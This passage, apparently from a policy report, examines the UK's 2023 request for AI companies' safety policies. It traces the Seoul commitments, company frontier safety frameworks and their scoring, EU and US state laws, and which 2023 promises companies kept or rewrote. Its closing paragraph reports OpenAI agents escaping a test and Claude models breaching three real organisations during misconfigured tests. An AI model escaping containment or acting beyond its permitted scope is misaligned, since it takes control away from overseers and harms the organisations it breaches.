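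Jurisdiction would still limit a British law. The committee acknowledged that most of the developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's legal reach. Parliament could restrict what they sell in Britain, but would find it much harder to stop a training run in Texas or recall a Chinese model whose weights were already public. This is a good reason to have international rules alongside domestic ones, but a weaker reason to forgo domestic rules, since Google DeepMind is based in London and other developers want British customers.

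Prime Minister Andy Burnham prioritised international action on AI when he gave evidence to senior MPs on 30 November 2026. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that he feared AI systems would soon build better models without humans. He wanted the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group.

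10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his four proposed guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, an approach close to Donelan's in 2023. The statement commits the government to passing the cyber security bill but does not mention a bill on frontier AI.

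## From the request to company frameworks and law

On 21 May 2024, almost seven months after the UK published the first submissions, 16 companies signed commitments for the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, due in France in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists among the signatories all seven companies that had answered Donelan, counting Google DeepMind as Google. The other nine were Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. METR reports that four more companies joined later.

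### From a menu to promises

In 2023 the UK government offered companies a list of practices to choose from. In Seoul the companies made eight commitments, also voluntary, which cover mostly the same topics as the paper's chapter on responsible capability scaling.

| Practice in the UK's paper | Seoul commitments | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before development and deployment, and keep monitoring | Assess risks throughout a model's life, but before and during training only "as appropriate" | Looser before training |
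| Set testable thresholds, with lower buffers | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples | Firmer on explanation; buffers dropped |
| Commit to specific mitigations at each threshold, then reassess the risk | Explain how mitigations will be chosen; continue only if the remaining risk is below the threshold | Looser on the measures, firmer on the result |
| Fit mitigations to each stage and start with releases that are easy to reverse | No order of release | Dropped |
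| Prepare to pause | Do not develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risk below the threshold | Much firmer |
| Share details with governments and other companies | Tell the public how the company is keeping the commitments; tell trusted actors more "as appropriate" | Firmer towards the public, looser towards governments |
| Set up internal accountability and outside verification | Assign roles and resources; explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Verification became optional |

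The most important change concerns pausing. In its paper, the UK Government asked companies to prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the agreed mitigations were in place. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if no mitigation could bring its risk below the threshold. Suppose a company's model breaks into ten of twenty practice networks, and the company has already installed every filter and security measure it promised. The paper's condition for a pause is not met, although the company should still reassess the remaining risk. Under the Seoul commitments, the company has to stop if it finds that the filters do not work well enough.

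This partly answers Oliver Habryka's complaint about Anthropic's policy, that a company whose measures are always ready never has to stop. But the company still judges for itself how much risk remains. AWSInsider (2024) called the new limits "kill thresholds", which is a little too strong because a company that crosses one can continue if it brings the risk back down.

The signatories agreed to publish how they had chosen each threshold and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. The UK had only hinted at such a duty to explain. They also agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had breached a threshold. Under the UK's stricter 2023 test, different observers with the same information should reach the same answer. Companies no longer had to set a lower buffer threshold, but they promised to monitor how close a model was to the actual threshold.

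Governments lost the most from the redrafting. The paper had asked companies to inform the authorities when a model reached a threshold and again before they deployed it. In Seoul, companies promised only to share extra detail with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments", where appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, and none of the 16 signatories had its headquarters in Britain. The commitments therefore gave British officials no particular claim to hear about a dangerous model, even though Britain had helped to negotiate them.

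The text the companies signed also left out the paper's advice on releasing models in stages, including its warning that nobody can recall published weights. Signatories promised to secure only "unreleased" weights. The omission probably made the text easier for Meta and Mistral AI to sign, since both published weights.

Besides the numbered commitments, the companies affirmed a list of "current best practices", such as red teaming, protection against insiders, rewards for people who report flaws, and research on risks to society. The list closely follows the White House commitments of July 2023, and like them it covers labels for AI-generated sound and pictures but not text. It omits misuse monitoring and controls on training data, which British officials had added to the White House list. Capability scaling was the only UK addition that appeared in the Seoul commitments in a recognisable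 form.

### The first frameworks

Six of the seven companies that answered the UK have published a safety framework.

| Company | First framework | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | A wish that all frontier developers would adopt such a policy |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | Research on catastrophic risk had fallen far behind |
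| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Future models may bring new risks |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | The Seoul commitments |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | The Seoul commitments |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | The Seoul commitments |
| Inflection | None | | |

OpenAI released its framework 52 days after the UK announced the submissions. OpenAI (2023) introduced it as a response to the state of research on catastrophic risks from AI, which it said had "fallen far short of where we need to be". Unlike the company's submission, the framework contained a rule tied to a level of risk. OpenAI (2024) summarised the rule on the day of the Seoul commitments, saying that the company would not release a new model that crossed the "Medium" threshold until safeguards had brought its score back to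 "Medium".

Google DeepMind published *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* four days before the Seoul commitments. In it, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that AI breakthroughs might eventually bring risks "beyond those posed by present-day models". The company had given the same reason for exploring a new scheme in its submission, so the two documents probably belong to one line of work.

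Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which was the deadline set in Seoul. Microsoft was the most explicit about the connection, writing that its framework "has its genesis" in the Seoul commitments. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* said the company was sharing its framework "in line with the commitment" it had made in Seoul. Amazon described its framework as "consistent with" its endorsement of the commitments, which leaves open whether it would have written one anyway.

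British officials had asked these three companies in 2023 when they would consider it unsafe to continue, and after more than 15 months all three had answered.

- **Meta** named catastrophic outcomes in two fields, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. METR quotes its promise to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios leading to them and nobody could reduce the risk.
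- **Microsoft** would rate models as low, medium, high or critical risk for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. A model rated high or critical would need safeguards that brought it down to medium or low. If Microsoft found a risk it could not reduce enough, it would pause both development and deployment.
- **Amazon** set one threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The weapons threshold is a model that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" one, with help beyond what other public sources offer. If safeguards failed, Amazon would not deploy the model.

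The weapons threshold resembles the comparison with internet access that Amazon made for its Titan models in 2023, but the framework adds what the company would do if a later model failed it. That rule covers only deployment, although Amazon had also promised in Seoul not to develop such a model.

Once Microsoft had its own framework, it no longer had to refer readers to OpenAI's policy. The framework applies to any model that Microsoft's own teams are optimising for frontier capabilities, and to any whose initial training uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. Staff first test general skills, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, as an early warning. If a model does unusually well, they examine it more closely for the three dangers, partly by training it further or connecting it to tools to draw out its full abilities. Microsoft repeats the tests at least every six months.

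Inflection is the exception. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in a 2026 revision, still lists it among six companies that promised a framework but had not published one, along with 01.AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before Seoul. Inflection no longer builds frontier models, so it has little use for a frontier framework, though it is less clear why it promised one at Seoul.

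METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the last two signatories, IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on devices such as phones. In total, the 20 signatories have produced 12 frameworks.

### How much the request explains

The best evidence that the request influenced companies concerns OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Officials asked each for its scaling policy, in draft if necessary. Neither had finished one, but both replied that they were working on something and published a policy within seven months. OpenAI had publicly told a government that a policy was coming, so it would have found it awkward not to produce one. OpenAI (2025) listed the Preparedness Framework in a report on its progress since the Bletchley and Seoul summits, the closest any of the seven companies came to crediting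 the UK's request.

But this evidence does not show that the request started the work. By 26 October OpenAI had chosen four kinds of risk to track and was setting up a team to study them. It could have done this in the few weeks after Donelan's letter, but it had more likely begun earlier. ARC Evals' proposal and Anthropic's policy both appeared that September, and either could have prompted a competitor to respond. When UK Government officials announced the submissions, they described capability scaling as "something several are already putting into action", which suggests that some companies had started before the request.

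The request probably affected timing. OpenAI had to describe its plans by a certain day, and companies often settle what they think when they have to write it down for someone. How much time this saved is a guess, because no OpenAI draft from August or October 2023 is public. An August draft would suggest that the request brought the announcement forward by a few weeks at most, while a first draft from October would suggest that it mattered much more.

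The timing of Google DeepMind's releases suggests that the summits prompted them more than the letter did. On the day the company published its framework, the forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* called it disappointing and expressed hope that the company had been "rushing to get something out" before Seoul. This was only an outsider's guess, but it became more plausible the following February, when the company released an updated version a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported. The timing could be a coincidence, but a summit is a natural deadline because executives expect questions there.

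The case that the request directly prompted the frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon is very weak. They answered it in October 2023 without promising a policy, and they still had not published one in May 2024, when they signed a commitment to do so by a set deadline. All three published in the month of the deadline. Six more frameworks came from Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. By the UK government's account, Donelan wrote to seven companies, and these six were not among those that answered. If that account is right, the request cannot have directly prompted these six, which are half of the 12 frameworks.

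METR counted three full frameworks in August 2024, three months after the Seoul commitments, and 12 by December 2025. The three frameworks that preceded the commitments came from companies that had all been thinking about catastrophic risk before Donelan made her request.

The request could still deserve indirect credit if it helped bring about the Seoul commitments. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul one, and the Seoul text repeats the UK Government's definition of frontier AI almost word for word. Participants at Bletchley discussed the companies' submissions and pressed all frontier developers to publish policies, which the Seoul signatories later agreed to do. The submissions had also shown officials that four of the seven companies did not promise a scaling policy when asked only to describe their policies.

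Similar wording is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the British paper and the Seoul text share an earlier source, METR's 2023 proposal. METR's parent organisation at the time helped with the British paper, and Amazon thanked METR for comments on its own framework. Governments unaware of Donelan's letter could have asked companies for thresholds and mitigations after reading Anthropic's policy. The Seoul text also required little new from companies that had acted early. OpenAI welcomed it as "aligning with steps we have already taken".

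Statements from the time do little to settle the matter. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI*, officials wrote that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so", but did not explain why some had. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary promises were enough. The department called them "a historic first" and evidence of Britain's continuing role, as a summit host would be expected to do. Amazon gave credit more widely, telling AWSInsider that the commitments were in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort", which would include the White House promises as well as Bletchley.

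The request seems to have contributed modestly to company frameworks and law. It probably hurried OpenAI, may have hurried Google DeepMind, and had almost no direct effect on other companies. Its larger effect, if it had one, was to make scaling policies something governments asked companies for, which made the Seoul agreement easier to reach. Without the request, Britain would probably still have held its summit, and Anthropic and METR would still have been promoting scaling policies to everyone who attended. A similar agreement could well have followed, perhaps later or with vaguer terms.

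### What the frameworks contain

A company could keep its Seoul promise by publishing a framework with very little in it, and some companies' frameworks came close to that. In December 2025 METR compared all 12 frameworks and found that nine set capability thresholds, the central element of the Seoul commitments, while those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. Nine companies gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon and xAI were among those that gave conditions only for halting deployment. All 12 described safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy.

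METR recorded only whether an element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* is much more demanding. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, scored each framework against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four headings with equal weight:

- identifying risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet;
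- analysing risks, which includes deciding how much risk to accept and turning that decision into thresholds;
- treating risks through security, safeguards and monitoring;
- governing the process through clear responsibilities, challenge from inside the company, and audits.

For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider", because outsiders cannot hold a company to something it only says it might do. One researcher gave the initial scores under the first three headings, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and SaferAI published the reasoning behind each. The table gives percentages from the 2026 revision for the six companies that also answered the UK's request.

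| Company | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| Median of all 12 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best score on every criterion | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

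The other six scored between 8 per cent (Cohere) and 24 per cent (G42, which came third overall). SaferAI discloses that it had helped G42 write its framework, which is a possible conflict of interest.

The last row shows that a company that copied the best provision on each subject from its competitors would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The researchers find this somewhat encouraging, since each of those provisions is already in some company's framework. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow methods that banks and airlines have used for decades. It is narrowest in risk analysis, where even the best provisions are weak and companies may be waiting for better science.

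SaferAI's researchers used a much harder standard than the British government's list, and call their benchmark aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent, down from 82 in the Leverhulme review, does not mean that it got worse. The rankings are easier to compare. Anthropic came first both times, and Meta rose from last of six to third because its framework describes in detail how an attacker might use a model and how the company would watch for new dangers after release.

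Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to be meaningful. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on a broader range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI's researchers explain that they assessed only the frameworks, and that Google DeepMind's relies heavily on discretionary wording. As with the 2023 submissions, a company with good safety practices can score badly if its lawyers are cautious about what it commits to in writing.

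The researchers describe other limits of the study. A framework earns marks for having a process even if the process is poor, so a company could gain marks for a clearly written threshold that is far too high. The scores also do not show whether companies follow their frameworks, and they go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version that it replaced in February 2026, the same month Microsoft revised its framework.

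Set beside the British paper, the detailed results show which practices companies had taken up:

| Practice in the UK's paper | What SaferAI's researchers found |
|---|---|
| Look for unexpected dangers in open-ended tests | No company scored above 10 per cent for a process to find new kinds of risk |
| Define how much risk is acceptable | Every company scored below 25 per cent |
| Decide in advance how to approve or stop a model | Ten of 12 scored at least 50 per cent |
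| Tell governments about dangerous models | Anthropic promised notice if a model needed more than its level 2 protection; Google DeepMind "aimed" to share information |
| Let outside testers discuss their results | Every company scored zero for promising not to interfere with testers' reports |
| Use independent audits | G42 promised annual external audits; Anthropic promised roughly annual ones, limited to whether it followed its procedures |

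Anthropic's promise to give notice improves on the version of its policy that IAPS examined, which mentioned governments only in connection with an extreme emergency.

The pattern in these results resembles the changes between London and Seoul. Companies did well on deciding whether to proceed, where the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text is firm, and badly on outside scrutiny, where they only have to explain what they do, "if at all". The Seoul text may have shaped what companies wrote, but it is at least as likely that companies disliked outside scrutiny all along and that their reluctance weakened first the commitments and then the frameworks.

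Later reviewers have found some of the same faults. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found company policies that lacked quantitative thresholds, and SaferAI's researchers suggest treating the frameworks mainly as tools for companies to improve their own methods. The frameworks are less useful to outsiders who want to predict what a company will do or show afterwards that it broke a commitment.

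### From promises to legal duties

Legislators began to require these documents in 2025. The European Union and California did so in quite different ways.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models posing "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, protect the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for the European Commission to start enforcing them.

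The requirement to write a safety framework is in a code of practice, published in July 2025, rather than in the Act itself. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. As *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, signatories have to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act.

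The code is the closest any law has come to adopting the British chapter on capability scaling. Signatories must define levels of risk for each danger. METR quotes the requirements that these levels be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, which prevents a company from relying only on thresholds its model has already passed and makes it plan for the next one. Signatories must also leave a margin for error, much like the buffer that was left out of the Seoul commitments, and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They report to the AI Office before they put a model on the market, and normally have to bring in independent evaluators. The code lists staged release only as one possible safeguard.

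The framework goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary. British officials had wanted companies to share their policies with both governments and the public, with more detail for governments.

#### California

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Its main duty, as METR quotes it, is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It would almost certainly not cover a company of Inflection's size.

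In this framework, a developer must describe its approach to thresholds, mitigations, security for unreleased weights, internal governance, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models that only its own staff use. These requirements match most of the British practices on scaling. But the developer only has to describe its approach, which may be weak. California does not require a developer to pause when a model reaches a threshold, to tell officials that it has reached one or to have an outside audit. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

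The main change in California's law is that companies must "comply with" their own frameworks. Until 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked embarrassment, but in California it now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that makes an important change to its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so that readers can tell when a promise has become weaker.

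Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. If a developer writes "we will pause training if the model breaks into ten of twenty networks", a regulator can show that it broke its promise, which is much harder to show if the developer writes "we may consider additional measures as appropriate". Such discretionary language lowers a company's score in SaferAI's study but protects it in court. Minimum standards for the content of frameworks would reduce this problem, but legislators would have to choose thresholds that experts still dispute.

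Anthropic may be an early example of how companies will adapt. In December 2025, the month before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI's researchers scored the older policy because they considered it more comprehensive. Having two documents lets a company keep making ambitious voluntary promises without risking a fine for each, but readers have to work out which promises are legally enforceable.

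#### New York

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's model in requiring large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. This deadline is much closer than California's to the British paper's request that companies report signs of severe risk as soon as possible.

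## What became of the companies' statements

Most of what the seven companies published in October 2023 described existing practice or general aims, so only a few of their statements are specific enough to check three years later. Four of the six in the table are at least partly OpenAI's. OpenAI was more specific than most of its competitors, and former employees have since told journalists much about what it did.

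| Company | What it told the UK in 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It planned to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to controlling superhuman AI | Broken, though OpenAI disputes what it promised |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | A joint board had to approve the deployment of their most capable models | Broken in 2022, before they published it; present status unknown |
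| Anthropic | It would pause scaling or delay deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models | Changed in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Changed in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | It would deploy a way to identify AI-generated pictures and sound across its new frontier systems | Largely kept, by its own account |
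| OpenAI | It published a system card for each new system it deployed | Largely kept, sometimes late |

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded it in May 2024. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Holmes reported in The Information that OpenAI described this as folding the researchers into its wider research organisation.

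OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20 per cent of the company's computing power it had been promised, according to the half-dozen people familiar with its work interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI divided its computing power among teams every quarter, and teams could request spare capacity in between. Managers routinely refused the team's requests, even though it was far below its promised share. When he resigned, Leike complained publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

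Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned after a staff rebellion. Another said the shortage had begun earlier. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

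OpenAI had also never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 could do 100 units of work a year. One of Kahn's sources thought the pledge might mean 20 per cent in each of four years, or 80 units in total. It might also mean 5 per cent a year, or 20 units in total. Or the team might get 1 or 2 per cent in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 per cent in the fourth.

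Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that the team's actual share was about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Under the last of those readings, the team was roughly on schedule when OpenAI closed it with three years left.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. When US senators asked about the pledge in summer 2024, it said it had "always intended" the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it continued to uphold the commitment. The original announcement gives the first claim some support. In it, OpenAI called the team its main bet on aligning superhuman AI but also said it expected many other teams to contribute.

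The answer that the computing power was for "safety work across the company" fits badly with OpenAI's submission to the British government. There, OpenAI promised the computing power "to this effort" immediately after describing the Superalignment team's plan, and the next sentence is about how the team would share its results. OpenAI also discussed its other safety work, such as preparing for misuse and improving security, but did not offer it any of the 20 per cent. "Safety work across the company" could include filters for the current version of ChatGPT, which would do little to solve the problem OpenAI had described.

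It is fairer to call the pledge broken than to call its outcome unknown. In 2023 OpenAI presented it as support for a particular team with a particular plan, but it gave that team too little computing power and then closed it. A strict reader could still call the outcome unknown because the four years end in July 2027, and by then OpenAI might have used the promised amount of computing power for work on aligning superhuman AI elsewhere in the company.

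### The safety board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft both told the UK that their joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed the most capable models before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged to The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. In the article, which The Lowdown Blog (2024) reposted, he said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

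Microsoft at first denied Kokotajlo's claim. In February 2023 it had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". The denial made his account easier to discount. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the claim as his only specific complaint in the article and warned that anyone hoping for startling allegations would probably be disappointed.

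Microsoft later confirmed the test. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reported in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* that the confirmation came after The New Yorker published its investigation in April 2026. It probably came much earlier, because The Lowdown Blog's 2024 repost of the New York Times article already says that Microsoft "initially" denied the claims.

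Citing The New Yorker, Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, and that Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

The test took place about a year before the submissions, so neither company broke a promise it had already made to the UK. But both described the board as a working check and used GPT-4 as their example, even though Microsoft had avoided the check with that model. Microsoft wrote that it had "exercised this review process" on GPT-4. That may be literally true, since the board did review the model at some point, but a reader in October 2023 would have concluded that the review came before any member of the public used it.

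OpenAI also wrote that it had learned "valuable lessons" from the review. If the India test was among them, it would have been the most useful one to share, because the UK wanted to know whether companies' internal checks worked. The people who wrote the submissions may not have known about the test. Microsoft's spokesman seems to have had the facts wrong in 2024.

It is unclear what has happened to the joint board since. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, covers the company's progress since the Bletchley and Seoul summits but does not mention the board. It describes an internal advisory group that assesses risks and a committee of OpenAI's directors that can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Both of these newer bodies belong to OpenAI, so neither gives another company a say.

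### Commitments that Anthropic and Google rewrote

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, until version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect without it on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic built the new version around published plans for improving safety and reports on the risks of its models.

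Anthropic's reason was competition. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace of development, and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it adopted the policy unilaterally.

The new condition also makes a pause least likely when it might matter most. If two equally advanced companies both have models they cannot make safe, each can cite the other as its reason to continue, and neither pauses. A company far ahead could stop without falling behind, but it is also under the least pressure to cut corners on safety. Only a law or an agreement between the companies would get two equally advanced competitors to stop together.

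It is more accurate to say that Anthropic changed its promise than that it broke it, because the company announced the revision and published the new text. The difference may matter little to anyone who relied on the original promise. In 2023, Paul Christiano wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy, and he might have had this kind of change in mind. A pause commitment that the company can withdraw is evidence of what it intends now, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when pausing becomes expensive.

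In its submission, Google DeepMind cited the bans on weapons and some kinds of surveillance in Google's AI Principles. Google replaced those principles in February 2025 with a version that does not include the bans. Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Google's new principles still refer to international law and human rights, so Google can say it has kept the underlying values, but they are harder for an outsider to check. Under the old rule, an outsider could check fairly easily whether Google was building AI for a weapon. Now the outsider has to judge whether a particular weapon respects human rights, and Google's lawyers will have their own opinion on that.

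### Promises that OpenAI kept

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that once it developed a technique for identifying images, video and audio made by its models, it would deploy the technique "broadly across our new frontier systems". By February 2025, according to its update, it was attaching a record of origin to every image from DALL-E 3 and every video from its Sora model. It had also watermarked the output of Voice Engine, a speech model it had released only as a research preview.

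OpenAI has done close to what it promised. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which acknowledges that the record of origin is useful only if users do not remove it. The promise did not cover text, so the lack of a watermark in ChatGPT's writing does not break it.

OpenAI's record on system cards is slightly worse. It told the UK government that publishing them for new systems was a key part of its approach, and noted that it had published the card for DALL-E 3 before releasing the model. The 2025 update lists cards for GPT-4o, o1, Sora and an agent called Operator. However, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024 and dates its card to August. It also promised a card for its deep research tool "before we expand access", which implies that the first users already had the tool without one. These delays are disappointing, but they didn't break a commitment, because OpenAI had never promised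 a deadline.

OpenAI also delivered the scaling policy it had promised. Besides limiting releases, the policy barred OpenAI from further developing a model that still scored above "high" after safeguards.

### A systematic study

Six statements that happen to be checkable are a poor sample of the companies' conduct. No systematic study has followed up on the UK submissions, but one has examined the White House commitments, which covered six of the UK's nine areas. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

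Researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Leaks and news reports did not affect the scores. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent). The whole team discussed the rest.

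The table lists the results for the seven companies that answered the UK government's request alongside their scores in the Leverhulme review of October 2023. The points are based on the percentages.

| Company | White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | Points out of 30 | Leverhulme review, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 25 | 74% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 24 | 82% |
| Google | 77% | 23 | 75% |
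| Microsoft | 73% | 22 | 75% |
| Amazon | 67% | 20 | 58% |
| Meta | 67% | 20 | 48% |
| Inflection | 37% | 11 | Not scored |

These seven averaged 69 per cent. The eight companies that signed two months later averaged 45, and Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored 13. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the commitments suited their existing business better, though they may instead have been more diligent.

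The order is nearly the same as in 2023, with the same four companies at the top and Amazon and Meta behind them. This is only weakly reassuring, because both studies mainly measured how well companies document themselves. OpenAI came first in a study whose cut-off was seven months after it had closed the Superalignment team. The White House text did not mention the 20 per cent pledge, so the closure could not lower OpenAI's score.

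#### Security and reporting

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Inflection, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure matches the individual scores they describe. Of the five companies that scored above zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the other two must have met one.

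The researchers acknowledge that a low score here may only mean that a company was keeping its defences secret. It can also mean that the researchers overlooked something or wanted stronger evidence. They found that only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats as part of its security standard, but Google DeepMind's submission to the UK, public since October 2023, describes a "dedicated team for insider threat and abuse" at Google.

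The companies also did poorly on outside reporting of flaws, averaging 34 per cent, with eight scoring zero. This is harder to excuse, since a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for sharing information with governments, because both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Inflection had all made the same promise in July 2023, but Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that they had kept it.

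#### Points for very little

The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures. Many companies got full marks because they made no models that produced either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

Other points were easy to earn because the commitments were loosely worded. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", without saying how. Meta earned the point through its partnerships with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its messaging platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse those organisations fight. Because the researchers had no agreed definition to apply, they credited any constructive step, even if a company did something else that undermined it. They questioned whether commitments this general mean anything.

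The scores also could not show whether companies had acted because of the White House commitments. A company that already ran red-teaming exercises in June 2023 would score the same as one that started them in response.

### Why vague statements survive

Google DeepMind wrote in 2023 that it was "working to evolve" what it disclosed about frontier models and was considering what else to put in model cards. In 2025 critics complained that Google's cards for new models were late or thin. Their complaint was reasonable, but the submission had not set a date or a minimum length. Meta defended open weights but also accepted that open licences did not suit every model, so it could publish or withhold any later model without contradicting its statement.

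Some of the most serious failures since then involved matters on which a company had made no promises. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. OpenAI's submission had described its tests of GPT-4 in some detail but did not promise to contain a model during a test, so the escape broke no commitment in the submission. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

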